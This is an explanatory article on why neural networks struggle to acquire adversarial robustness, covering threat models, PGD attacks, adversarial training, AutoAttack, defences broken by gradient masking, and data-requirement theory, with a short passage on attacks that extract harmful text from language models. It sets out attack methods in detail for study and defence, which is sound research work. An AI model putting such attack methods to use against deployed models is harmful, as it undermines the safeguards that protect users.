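# Why adversarial robustness is hard for neural networks to acquire

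## What adversarial robustness is and how it is trained and measured

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone makes small, deliberately chosen changes to its input. Most research on it concerns image classifiers, which are neural networks that take in a picture as a list of pixel values and return one label from a fixed set, such as "cat" or "truck". Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until it correctly labels most of a large set of example pictures. Networks trained this way do very well on new photographs, but they fail on photographs that someone has deliberately altered, often too slightly for a person to see.

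Such an altered input is called an adversarial example. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, made one for GoogLeNet, an image classifier, by shifting each pixel value by the equivalent of the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. The same altered picture often fools several networks with different designs and training data, so the cause cannot be a fault in one particular network.

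Researchers have since learned to train networks that resist such changes much better, but robustness still lags well behind ordinary accuracy. They disagree about why. Proposed causes include a shortage of training data, the geometry of spaces with thousands of dimensions, the patterns that networks learn from images, the bias of the training algorithm, and limits on network size and computation. The disagreement involves a few exactly defined quantities.

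### Threat models and robust risk

Write x for an image, y for its correct label and f_c(x) for the score that the network gives to class c. The network's answer is the class with the highest score. In CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes on which many of the experiments in this field run, an image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so x is a list of 3,072 numbers, here scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A perturbation δ is a list of 3,072 changes to those numbers. It produces an adversarial example when

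argmax_c f_c(x + δ) ≠ y and δ ∈ Δ,

where Δ is the set of changes that the attacker may make. The choice of Δ is the threat model. Usually Δ contains every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, for some measure of size ‖·‖ (a norm) and some maximum ε, the perturbation budget. Two norms dominate the literature:

- The ℓ∞ norm, ‖δ‖∞ = max_i |δ_i|, is the largest change to any single pixel value. A budget of 8/255, standard for CIFAR-10, lets the attacker move every value up or down by 8 of the 255 brightness steps.
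- The ℓ2 norm, ‖δ‖₂ = √(Σ δ_i²), is the ordinary straight-line length of the change. The standard CIFAR-10 budget is 0.5.

Neither set contains the other. An attacker who uses the whole ℓ∞ budget on all 3,072 values makes a change of ℓ2 length 1.74, more than three times what the ℓ2 budget permits. The ℓ2 budget, however, lets the attacker change a single pixel value by 0.5, which the ℓ∞ budget does not permit.

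A threat model must also specify what the attacker knows. In the white-box setting, which is the usual one, the attacker has the network, including its weights. In a black-box setting, the attacker either can only query the network or must build the attack on another network and hope it works on the target.

The budget must be small enough that the true label stays the same. An attacker who could change each pixel value by more than 0.5 could turn any picture into a uniform grey square, which no classifier could identify. Even a sensible ε only roughly matches human perception, since a slight rotation has a large norm but leaves the picture recognisable. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) therefore treat robustness to small norm-bounded changes as necessary but not sufficient in *RobustBench*.

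Ordinary training tries to make the standard risk small. This is the average loss over images and labels drawn from the data distribution D:

R(θ) = E_(x,y)∼D [ L(θ, x, y) ].

Here θ stands for the weights and L for a loss function that is large when the answer is bad. The robust risk lets the attacker move first:

R_rob(θ) = E_(x,y)∼D [ max_(δ∈Δ) L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

If L is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, then 1 − R is the expected clean accuracy (the share of unaltered images that the network gets right) and 1 − R_rob is the expected robust accuracy (the share that it gets right whatever the attacker does within the budget). Robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, because the attacker can leave an image unchanged. In training, L is normally the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. Unlike a count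 of errors, the cross-entropy has a useful gradient.

### A linear example

For a linear classifier one can work out the worst perturbation exactly. Let the score be wᵀx, with a positive score meaning one class and a negative score the other. A perturbation adds wᵀδ = Σ w_i δ_i to the score. Under an ℓ∞ budget each term can contribute at most ε|w_i|, and it does so when δ_i = ε·sign(w_i). The largest possible shift is therefore

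max_(‖δ‖∞≤ε) wᵀδ = ε Σ |w_i| = ε‖w‖₁.

With 3,072 inputs, weights of +0.01 or −0.01, and ε = 8/255, the worst-case shift in a linear classifier's score is 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96. If each pixel value instead moves up or down by 8/255 at random, most of the contributions cancel, and the standard deviation of the shift is only ε‖w‖₂ ≈ 0.017, smaller by a factor of √3,072 ≈ 55. Random noise of this size therefore almost never changes the answer for an image with a score of 0.5, but an attacker who knows the signs of the weights can flip it by pushing the score down to −0.46.

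Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on a linear classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 7s in MNIST, a standard collection of digit images. The classifier got 1.6% of unaltered digits wrong. After a worst-case change of 0.25 per pixel, it got 99% wrong, though people can still read the altered digits.

### Projected gradient descent

A neural network is not linear, so no formula gives its worst perturbation. Over a short distance, though, it behaves roughly like a linear function, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels plays the part of w. Goodfellow's fast gradient sign method uses this once: it adds ε·sign(∇ₓL) to the image and stops. If the gradient changes direction along the way, a single long stride can miss. Projected gradient descent (PGD), now the basic attack in the field, takes many shorter ones. Under an ℓ∞ budget it runs as follows:

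1. Add a random number between −ε and ε to each pixel value, to get a starting point.
2. Hold the weights fixed and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values.
3. Move each pixel value by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss, ignoring how steep the gradient is.
4. Wherever the total change from the original image now exceeds ε, cut it back to ε. Then cut any pixel value outside the range 0 to 1 back into it.
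5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

In symbols, with Π for the cutting back (the projection),

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α·sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) ).

The attack increases the loss L, but it is called "descent" because climbing L is the same as descending −L. For an ℓ2 budget, the step follows the gradient itself, and the projection shrinks δ to length ε if it is longer. Attackers often repeat the run from several random starts and count the attack on an image as successful if any run succeeds. For example, in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) used 20 steps of ε/4 with three restarts on small images of clothing and found that the loss levelled off before the last step.

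PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation, because the loss can have many separate peaks within the budget. The best early evidence that it comes close is from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They restarted PGD 100,000 times around individual images and found many distinct peaks, far apart but nearly equal in height. From this they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD, though they acknowledged that isolated higher peaks might exist that such attacks rarely find.

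### Adversarial training

The same paper gave adversarial training its standard form, as the problem of choosing weights that minimise the robust risk:

min_θ E_(x,y)∼D [ max_(δ∈Δ) L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The attacker solves the inner maximization problem, and the trainer solves the outer minimization problem. In practice, the trainer alternates between the two. For each small batch of training images, the trainer uses PGD to perturb every image to increase the current network's loss. The trainer then replaces the originals with the perturbed images, keeps the labels unchanged, and updates the weights with one ordinary training step to reduce the loss on them. This step changes the network, so the trainer must run PGD afresh for the next batch.

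A training step on the perturbed images might not lower the worst-case loss, because the worst perturbation changes as the weights change. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, shows that for smooth functions the gradient at the inner maximum still gives a descent direction for the worst-case loss. The theorem does not strictly apply here, because neural networks are not smooth everywhere and PGD finds the maximum only approximately. Mądry and colleagues nevertheless saw the adversarial loss fall steadily throughout training.

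Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 used seven PGD steps of size 2/255 within a budget of 8/255. Each PGD step takes about as much computation as a normal training step, so this method needs roughly eight times the computation of ordinary training. The wide network reached 87.3% clean accuracy, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture trained ordinarily. Its accuracy fell to 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack, which succeeded on nearly half of the images that the network had classified correctly.

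Substitutes that take less computation than the inner maximum often fail. Goodfellow and colleagues added random noise of the full permitted size to their MNIST training images, and the resulting networks still misclassified 86% to 90% of fast-gradient-sign examples, about as many as a network trained without noise (89.4%). The linear example suggests that this happens because random noise hardly ever points in the harmful direction, so training rarely includes the inputs the network needs to learn from. Training on fast-gradient-sign examples cut the error on such examples to 17.9%. But Mądry and colleagues found that, with large perturbation budgets, a network trained against this one-step attack overfits to the narrow set of perturbations it produces and has no resistance to the stronger PGD attack.

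### Measuring robust accuracy

Robust accuracy depends on every perturbation within the budget, and there are too many to try. Computing it exactly is NP-hard even for very small networks, and no known method scales to the networks people use in practice. Evaluators therefore run an attack and count the images that the network still classifies correctly. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) points out that this gives an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, because a stronger, undiscovered attack may succeed on more images. As the attack grew stronger, the accuracy of the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network above fell from 56.1% under the one-step attack to 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Certificates, which are proofs that no permitted change can alter the answer, give a lower bound. For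 one small network on the public leaderboard RobustBench, proofs cover 32.24% of test images and 32.64% survive attack, so its true robust accuracy lies between those figures.

An attack can also fail for reasons that have little to do with the network's robustness. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, identified two in standard PGD: the fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss. The result depends heavily on the step size, which evaluators have to guess. The problem with the loss appears when a network's scores are very large. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 changes none of the network's answers, but it brings the probability of the top class so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient of the loss to zero. PGD then has no direction to follow, and the network looks robust. Croce and Hein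 found a published CIFAR-10 network with almost exactly this defect, and dividing its scores by a constant made the attack work far better.

Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in sequence, each only on the images that survived the ones before:

- Two are versions of PGD that halve their own step size when progress stalls and then resume from the best point so far. One keeps the cross-entropy loss. The other uses a ratio of differences between scores, from which any constant multiplier cancels out.
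- A third, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer.
- The last, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It searches at random, and so can succeed where gradients are useless.

AutoAttack leaves the user nothing to tune, so results from different groups can be compared. Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 published models and found a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but two. They proposed it as a minimal test for new defences and did not claim that it was the strongest possible attack. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes it as the standard tool.

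RobustBench applies AutoAttack to submitted models and ranks them at fixed budgets, listing clean accuracy, robust accuracy under AutoAttack, and the lowest robust accuracy that any attack has achieved. It excludes networks whose gradients are zero almost everywhere, networks that behave randomly, and networks that solve an optimisation problem for each input, because standard attacks can fail on these even when the network isn't robust. AutoAttack can still overestimate robustness. One listed model had a published robust accuracy of 52.4% but scored 18.5% under AutoAttack. Square Attack had found many adversarial examples that the gradient attacks missed, despite having less information, so Croce and colleagues gave it 30 random starts, which lowered the model's robust accuracy to 7.4%. Fitting an attack to a defence in this way is called adaptive evaluation. AutoAttack now prints a warning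 whenever Square Attack finds many adversarial examples that the gradient attacks missed.

The last entry on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard is a network with ordinary training and no defence. Its clean accuracy is 94.78%, but its robust accuracy is 0.0% at both the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and the ℓ2 budget of 0.5. For every test image that the network classifies correctly, AutoAttack found a nearly identical one that it misclassifies. Measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound, but here the true value can't be lower because accuracy can't fall below zero.

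*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) asked how a network that generalises so well to new images can misclassify near-copies of them. It tentatively suggested that adversarial examples are so improbable that a test set almost never contains one, yet lie close to virtually every test image, much as there are rational numbers arbitrarily close to any point on the number line. The linear example shows that both can be true, because a random change has almost no effect while a chosen change of the same size alters the classification. It does not explain why ordinary training produces a network with no robustness at all, when adversarial training on the same images produces one that withstands the attack nearly half the time.

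## How robustness came to be regarded as hard

By 2024, researchers could describe robustness as hard to acquire without arguing the point. Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2024) began *Adversarial Robustification via Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* by saying that robustness is "conventionally believed" to be challenging for neural networks and to require plenty of training data. They later stated the belief more strongly, as the view that robustness "has to be learned using concrete data". They disagreed with this view and proposed a method that uses a pretrained image generator in place of training images.

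They cite three works for the belief: Schmidt and colleagues' *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), Carmon and colleagues' *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019), and Gowal and colleagues' *Improving Robustness Using Generated Data* (2021). Only the first title claims that robustness requires more data. The other two claim that extra data helps, and the extra images Gowal and colleagues used were artificial. The citations therefore support the claim that more data helps more strongly than the claim that only real data will work.

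Training on a large amount of data is not enough by itself, either. CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained on hundreds of millions of captioned images, can sort pictures into classes it was not specifically trained on. Choi and colleagues tested it on eight image collections and found that it averaged 70.3% accuracy on unaltered images. Under attack with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, its accuracy fell to 4.0%.

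### An early remedy

The first researchers to describe adversarial examples were fairly hopeful about them. Szegedy and colleagues reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that they had found one for every image they tried, on every network they studied. They suggested adding the examples to the training data, and tried this with a small network on the MNIST digits, continually replacing part of the pool of adversarial examples. The network's test error fell below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for similar networks trained with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and about 1.3% for those trained with dropout, which switches off random units during training. Szegedy and colleagues were using adversarial examples to improve ordinary accuracy, so these are error rates on unaltered digits.

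The same paper contains an early hint that robustness comes with lower accuracy. Szegedy and colleagues trained three linear classifiers on MNIST with different amounts of weight decay. Fooling the classifier with the most weight decay on every training image took an average distortion of 0.14 per pixel, compared with 0.062 for the one with the least. But its test error was 20%, compared with 7.4%.

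### Defences that did not last

Over the following years, researchers proposed many other defences, and most of those that outsiders re-examined failed. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a persistent cycle in which defences are proposed and then broken, starting with ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, all of which Carlini and Wagner evaded.

The best-known re-examination, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018), came a year after Mądry's paper. It examined nine papers accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, all of which claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the defences completely and one partially, each within the threat model its original paper had specified. Under attack, accuracy fell to 0% for four of the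 seven defences and to 5% and 9% for two others. The seventh, tested on MNIST, kept 55% accuracy, though Athalye and colleagues argue that its basic principle gives no protection and that only imperfections in practice stopped their best attack. These figures are for the defences alone, although some of the papers had combined theirs with adversarial training.

The other two papers used forms of adversarial training. Mądry's network had 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack, consistent with the original paper's claims. The other network had 15%, with the maximum perturbation set to about half the usual size.

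The seven broken defences all relied on gradient masking, which makes the gradient absent or misleading without removing the adversarial examples. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to one of 16 levels before classifying the image. A tiny change to a pixel then usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives PGD no direction to move in. But a change of 8/255 is enough to push most pixel values to a neighbouring level, and the right combination of such changes can still change the classification.

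Rounding causes what Athalye and colleagues call a shattered gradient, one that is missing or incorrect. They found two other ways that defences make gradients hard to use. Some defences make random choices each time they classify an image, so a gradient computed for one set of choices is unreliable for the next. Others pass the image through such a long chain of computations that the gradient shrinks towards zero or becomes extremely large. In each case, Athalye and colleagues found another way to estimate a useful gradient.

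They also listed warning signs that an evaluator can look for:

- An attack that takes one step succeeds more often than one that takes many.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack, which has strictly more information.
- Some images survive even with no limit on the perturbation, when the attacker could replace the whole picture.
- Random search finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.

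None of these should happen if the gradient attack is working properly.

Evaluation improved after this, but the defences did not improve nearly as much. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) tested thirteen recent defences from major conferences and circumvented all of them. Nearly all thirteen papers had included an adaptive evaluation, compared with about a third of papers in 2018 and almost none in 2017. But these evaluations often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence, without working out how to adapt it to the new one. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were consistently simpler than those in the original papers.

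One of the thirteen defences, k-winners-take-all, was designed to mask gradients. It kept only the k largest outputs in each layer and set the rest to zero, so that a small change to the image made the network's scores change abruptly. Several other papers claimed that their defence worked best when combined with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues found that many of these combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone.

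They chose the thirteen to illustrate different ideas, so the 100% failure rate is not an estimate for all published defences. They also acknowledge that some version of these techniques may help. But for most of the thirteen, they reduced accuracy to that of a baseline model without the defence. The original authors accepted the result in every case but one, where they did not reply. Even a careful evaluation by a defence's own developers is therefore weak evidence that it works. Athalye and colleagues also point out that an attacker needs only one method that works, whereas a defender must show that none does.

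### Progress on the leaderboard

Adversarial training held up under these tests, and the best results on CIFAR-10 have improved considerably since. At the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, Mądry's 2017 network had 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% robust accuracy. Among the RobustBench networks that Salvatore and colleagues examined in March 2026, a 2020 network by Wu and colleagues reaches 60.04% robust accuracy, a 2023 network by Peng and colleagues reaches 71.07%, and a 2024 network by Bartoldson and colleagues is more robust still.

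The recent networks have also recovered most of the lost clean accuracy. *Initial Query*, a test question for language models on Nicholas Carlini's website, reproduces part of an older copy of the leaderboard. In that copy, Peng's network has 93.27% clean accuracy, only 1.5 points below the ordinarily trained network at the bottom of the table. Another 2023 network ranks just behind Peng's, with 93.25% clean and 70.69% robust accuracy. Both used 50 million synthetic images in training.

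These numbers probably understate the progress, because Mądry's 45.8% comes from a 20-step PGD attack and the later figures come from AutoAttack, which is stronger. An attacker can defeat Peng's network on a little under a quarter of the images it classifies correctly, compared with nearly half for Mądry's. That is a real improvement, but the failure rate is still very high for small photographs in ten classes, after a decade of work on the problem.

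Adversarial training reduces clean accuracy more on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. Choi and colleagues compared two versions of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on about 500 test images. The ordinarily trained version had 74.4% clean accuracy and 5.2% robust accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The adversarially trained version had 55.0% clean accuracy and 51.0% robust accuracy. That budget is a mild threat model for images of this size. Spread evenly over all 150,528 pixel values, it allows each to change by only a third of a brightness step. The figures come from PGD on a mid-sized network, so they are weak evidence of the best results now achievable on ImageNet.

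### The cost of adversarial training

Adversarial training takes a lot of computation, mainly because the trainer has to attack every batch before training the network on it. With K attack steps, it takes about K + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training, which is eight times as much with Mądry's seven steps but only twice as much with a single step.

That factor multiplies any other increase in training compute, such as from a larger network or more images. The two 2023 networks used 50 million synthetic images, a thousand times the 50,000 in CIFAR-10's training set. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues still listed the difficulty of scaling adversarial training to ImageNet as one of its main weaknesses. They also noted that training against ℓ∞ perturbations gives only limited protection under other norms, so training once against them is not enough for a defender who worries about several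 threat models.

Cutting the attack to one step removes about three quarters of the computation. Wong and colleagues made this workable in *Fast is better than free* (2020) by starting each perturbation from a random point within the budget. Salvatore and colleagues list Wong's network at 43.21% robust accuracy, which is not far below Mądry's figure and was measured under a stronger attack.

Single-step adversarial training risks catastrophic overfitting, in which a network suddenly loses its robustness to PGD during training while still resisting the single-step attack. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (Lin, 2025) shows this happening in the ninth pass through the training data, at a perturbation budget of 16/255. Just before the collapse, some of the perturbed images no longer mislead the network. Training on these images bends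 the loss surface further, which produces more of them. The result is, in effect, unintended gradient masking against single-step attacks.

Lin reports that training can avoid the collapse if it suppresses these abnormal examples, or if it slightly perturbs the weights to disrupt the shortcuts behind the false robustness. So single-step training is a usable way to save computation, but its users have to keep testing the network with a stronger attack than the one used in training.

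### How researchers judged progress in 2025 and 2026

Recent assessments are more pessimistic than the leaderboard might suggest. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that even the "toy" problem of small norm-bounded perturbations remains largely unsolved, and that the field does not fully understand why networks are vulnerable. They blame slow progress partly on careless evaluation. Their paper first appeared as *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* and was retitled *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* for the 2026 conference version.

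As the new title implies, Rando and colleagues' main target is research on large language models. Someone attacking an image classifier has a fixed budget and the clear goal of causing a wrong label, whereas someone trying to get harmful text out of a language model can usually type anything, and success has no exact definition. Rando and colleagues argue that a field that cannot solve the well-defined problem has little hope of solving the vague one. They consider the objection that newer language models are harder to attack than older ones, and answer that this may be progress in the average case, but most models still fail under a determined attack.

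Other researchers have reached similar conclusions about images. Salvatore and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that networks are "nowhere near as robust as human vision". *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* says that adversarial training works, but that it scales poorly with model size, does not carry over between threat models and lowers accuracy on clean inputs. It adds that certified defences typically guarantee robustness only to changes too small for a person to notice. On RobustBench's website, *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, the leaderboard's maintainers count more than 2,000 papers on the topic and say it is still unclear which approaches really work.

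These judgements are compatible with the rise from 45.8% to 71.07%, because the leaderboard measures the best network's robustness on one small dataset under one threat model, while the critics are asking whether anyone has a general solution.

### Three senses of "hard"

People who call robustness hard may mean quite different things, and the evidence for one meaning is often poor evidence for another.

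Robustness is hard to find in the sense that researchers struggle to discover a method that produces it. The failed defences are direct evidence of this difficulty, which Tramèr and colleagues had in mind when they called developing defences "extraordinarily difficult". But a method that is hard to find can still be easy to use. A long run of failures is evidence about the ideas people tried and how carefully they tested them, and much weaker evidence about networks in general.

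Robustness can be **resource-intensive to train**, meaning that a method exists but needs more computation, data or network capacity than ordinary training, or reduces clean accuracy. Adversarial training is one such method. Choi and colleagues set out to challenge a belief of this kind, that robustness requires more training data. Refuting it would take a method that reaches comparable robustness without the extra data, and a fair account of any data that went into the method's components.

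Robustness would be **impossible to have** if no classifier could be both accurate and robust on the task at the chosen budget. The definition includes accuracy because a network that answers "cat" to everything is perfectly robust but, on CIFAR-10's ten equal classes, right only 10% of the time. Establishing impossibility requires a proof that applies to real images, and failed defences are not enough. Total impossibility is already ruled out for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, because the small certified network on RobustBench is proven robust on 32.24% of the test images. It is not known how much higher a network could go. Peng's 71.07% doesn't prove that a higher figure is possible, because it is only an upper bound on the真 robust accuracy of Peng's network.

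Human vision is the most natural reason to think that networks could be far more robust. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) calls the gap between people and machines "astonishingly large" and says that an attacker can often reduce a network with superhuman accuracy to random guessing. The comparison is imperfect, though, because people also seem vulnerable to some adversarial examples when they have little time to look. Human robustness has also never been tested with a white-box attack, in which the attacker computes a perturbation from the network's own gradients, because nobody can do that to a person.

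## The view that robustness needs more data than accuracy does

CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images are enough to teach a network to classify about 95% of new images correctly. On one view, the same images are far too few to teach it to resist perturbations. People who hold this view accept that a robust classifier exists and that a network could represent it. They claim that robustness has a higher sample complexity than accuracy, where sample complexity is the number of training examples a learner needs to do well on examples it has not seen.

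The most direct evidence is the gap between robust accuracy on training images and on test images. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, 2018) adversarially trained a wide network on CIFAR-10 until it classified nearly all of its training images correctly under attack. On test images, its robust accuracy was 47%, about 50 points lower. Its clean test accuracy was about 87%, so most of the failure to generalise was specific to robustness. On MNIST, the same procedure gave around 90% robust accuracy with only a small gap.

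### The Gaussian model

Schmidt and colleagues looked for the same gap in a problem simple enough to analyse exactly. There are two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and an unknown pattern θ of d numbers, scaled so that ‖θ‖₂ = √d and a typical entry has size about 1. An example of class y is the pattern, with its sign flipped if y = −1, plus noise:

x = yθ + σg,

where g is a list of d independent standard normal numbers and σ sets the noise level. Someone who knew θ would classify x by the sign of θᵀx. A learner has to estimate θ from examples.

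With a single example, the learner can estimate θ as w = yx = θ + σg. Take d = 3,072, as in a CIFAR-10 image, let every entry of θ be +1 or −1, and set σ = 4. The noise in each entry of w is four times the size of the signal, so only about 60% of the entries have the right sign. Yet w still classifies about 99.96% of new examples correctly. The score in favour of the correct class averages θᵀθ = 3,072. The noise terms have random signs and largely cancel, leaving a standard deviation of about 914, so the average is more than three standard deviations above zero. When the noise is large, the standard deviation is roughly σ²√d, so one example is enough for accurate classification as long as σ is at most a small multiple of d^(1/4).

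The attacker benefits from noise that does not cancel. As in the earlier linear example, an ℓ∞ attacker can lower the score by ε‖w‖₁, which depends on the sizes of the entries and not their signs. For the true pattern, ‖θ‖₁ = 3,072. For the one-example estimate, ‖w‖₁ is about 10,100, because noise inflates nearly every entry. An attacker with ε = 0.5 can take 1,536 from the score of a classifier that uses θ, which still leaves it almost perfectly robust. The same attacker takes about 5,050 from the classifier that uses w, more than its entire average score, and its robust accuracy is about 1.5%. (An ε of 0.5 is an eighth of the noise level here and is not comparable with 0.5 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1.)

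More examples help because averaging n of them reduces the noise in each entry to σ/√n. While noise still dominates, ‖w‖₁ is about 0.8σd/√n. The attacker's penalty stays below the average score of d only if

ε · 0.8σd/√n < d, or n > 0.64 ε²σ².

At the highest noise level where one example still gives good accuracy, σ² is proportional to √d, so the learner needs on the order of ε²√d examples for good robust accuracy. In the numerical case above, averaging eight examples raises robust accuracy to about 99%.

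Averaging is crude, but Schmidt and colleagues proved that no other method can do much better. Any learning algorithm, whatever its computing power, needs at least on the order of ε²√d/log d examples. In their proof, they draw each entry of θ at random from a standard normal distribution. After n examples, the best estimate of θ is the average of the examples shrunk towards zero by a factor of n/(σ² + n). If n is small enough, every entry of this estimate is smaller than ε. An attacker who knows the training examples can then subtract the whole estimate from images of class +1 and add it to images of class −1. This makes the two classes indistinguishable given the training examples, so any classifier learned from them can do no better on average than guessing. The attacker uses one perturbation per class, and it works against every classifier trained on those examples. This is a simple version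 of how adversarial examples transfer between real networks.

The theorem describes how the number of examples required grows with the dimension d, but its constants are too weak to give a useful minimum for images the size of CIFAR-10's. The proven minimum is ε²σ²/(8 ln d), which is only 0.86 of an example when d = 3,072, ε = 1 and σ² = √d.

### When a threshold removes the extra cost

Schmidt and colleagues' second model, a Bernoulli model, has the same sample complexity for accuracy as their first but a very different one for robustness. Every entry of the pattern and of each example is +1 or −1, and each entry of an example matches its class's pattern with probability 1/2 + τ, for a small τ of order d^(−1/4). With d = 3,072 and τ = 0.13, for instance, an entry matches 63% of the time. One example is again enough for good accuracy.

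Linear classifiers again need about √d examples, up to logarithmic factors, to resist attacks of size comparable to τ. Beyond ε = 3τ, which is about 0.4 here, every linear classifier has a robust error of at least one sixth, no matter how much data it is trained on. But a classifier can first replace each entry with +1 if it is zero or more and −1 otherwise. An attacker who can change each entry by less than 1 cannot move it across zero, so this threshold restores the original input exactly. The classifier learned from one example is then as accurate on attacked inputs as on clean ones.

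The broken defences that rounded pixel values did something similar, but many pixel values in photographs are close to a rounding boundary, whereas every value in the Bernoulli model starts one unit away from the only boundary.

MNIST is close to this model because most of its pixels are nearly black or nearly white. When Schmidt and colleagues replaced the first layer of an MNIST network with a fixed thresholding layer, the network needed significantly fewer images to become robust. At ε = 0.1 it nearly matched the best published results. On CIFAR-10, thresholding made no significant difference.

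Robust learning doesn't always require extra data. Two problems can be equally easy to learn accurately, yet one can need about √d times as much data as the other to learn robustly. The difference depends on whether the data have a structure that makes perturbations easy to undo, and on whether the classifier can use that structure.

### A problem that needs exponentially many examples

Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, constructed a problem in which the gap is much larger. Each input is again a list of d numbers:

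- The first d − 1 numbers are each +1 or −1 at random. A fixed lookup table φ, unknown to the learner, gives the label for every possible combination of them.
- The last number is the label multiplied by a tiny constant δ.

A classifier can be perfectly accurate using only the sign of the last number. There is also a perfectly robust classifier, which rounds each of the first d − 1 numbers to +1 or −1 and looks up the answer in φ. No perturbation of length less than 1 can change its result.

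The learner, however, has to discover φ. The attacker can set the last number to zero with a change of size δ, leaving only the first d − 1. The learner then knows the label if it saw that combination in training. Otherwise it can only guess, because Prach and Lampert choose φ at random from all possible tables. With d = 23, the table has about 4.2 million entries, and 50,000 examples cover at most 1.2% of them. Average robust accuracy is then at most 50.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. Each additional number doubles the size of the table, so the number of examples needed grows as 2^d.

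Prach and Lampert also proved that a number of examples exponential in the input dimension d is always enough, provided that the inputs are bounded and a classifier robust to ℓ∞ changes of size δ exists. With 37⌈1/δ⌉^d examples, copying the label of the nearest training example gives 99% robust accuracy against changes of size δ/2. For CIFAR-10 and δ = 8/255, that number has more than 4,600 digits, which illustrates how little a learner can do if all it knows about the data is that a robust classifier exists.

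Photographs have much more structure than a random table, where the label of one combination gives no information about any other. Mądry's network did far better than guessing on test images under attack, so it must have learned some robust patterns that carry over to new photographs. The construction proves that the gap between the data needed for robustness and for accuracy can be enormous, but experiments are needed to find out whether CIFAR-10 resembles it.

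### Experiments on dataset size

Schmidt and colleagues trained networks on subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of more than 600,000 photographs of house-number digits. The networks needed significantly more images to reach a given accuracy under attack than to reach the same accuracy on clean images. On SVHN, clean accuracy levelled off long before robust accuracy did as the training set grew.

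Prach and Lampert measured the effect with certified accuracy, using 1-Lipschitz networks. These are designed so that the change in the output scores is never longer than the change in the input. If the correct class leads every other class by more than √2·ε, no perturbation of ℓ2 length ε can change the answer. They allowed perturbations of length up to 36/255, or about 0.14, less than a third of the standard ℓ2 limit for CIFAR-10.

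One set of experiments used smaller and smaller subsets of CIFAR-10, with more passes over the smaller subsets to keep total computation the same. Each doubling of the data added about 5 percentage points of certified accuracy, up to roughly 62% on the full training set. If that continued, reaching 90% would take about 2.4 million images. The real number is probably higher, because the results from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 together suggest an S-shaped curve that flattens near the top. Adding artificial images kept raising certified accuracy, though with diminishing returns for 1-Lipschitz networks of fixed size. More computation on the same data helped much less than more data.

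Prach and Lampert tentatively explain the steady gain per doubling by suggesting that a classifier does better on a test image when the training set contains a similar one. They found that the distance from a test image to its nearest neighbour in the training set shrinks roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of images. From the rate, they estimated that CIFAR-10 behaves like data with about 28 dimensions, far fewer than the 3,072 values in each image. Even so, a nearest-neighbour classifier would need about 10³¹ images to have neighbours at a distance of around 1. If networks depended on close neighbours to the same degree, collecting more photographs would not be enough to make them robust.

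They also looked in CIFAR-10 for a counterpart to the tiny but perfectly predictive last number in their construction. For this they used principal components, which are perpendicular directions in the space of pixel values, ordered by how much the images vary along them. They kept only some of these directions and trained an ordinary network and a 1-Lipschitz network on what remained.

| Directions kept | Share of variance | Clean test accuracy, ordinary network | Certified test accuracy, 1-Lipschitz network |
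|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 72% | 43% | 31% |
| 1–512 | 98% | 91% | 61% |
| 513–3,072 | 2% | 85% | 9% |
| 1–16 and 513–3,072 | 74% | 86% | 35% |
| All | 100% | 94% | 62% |

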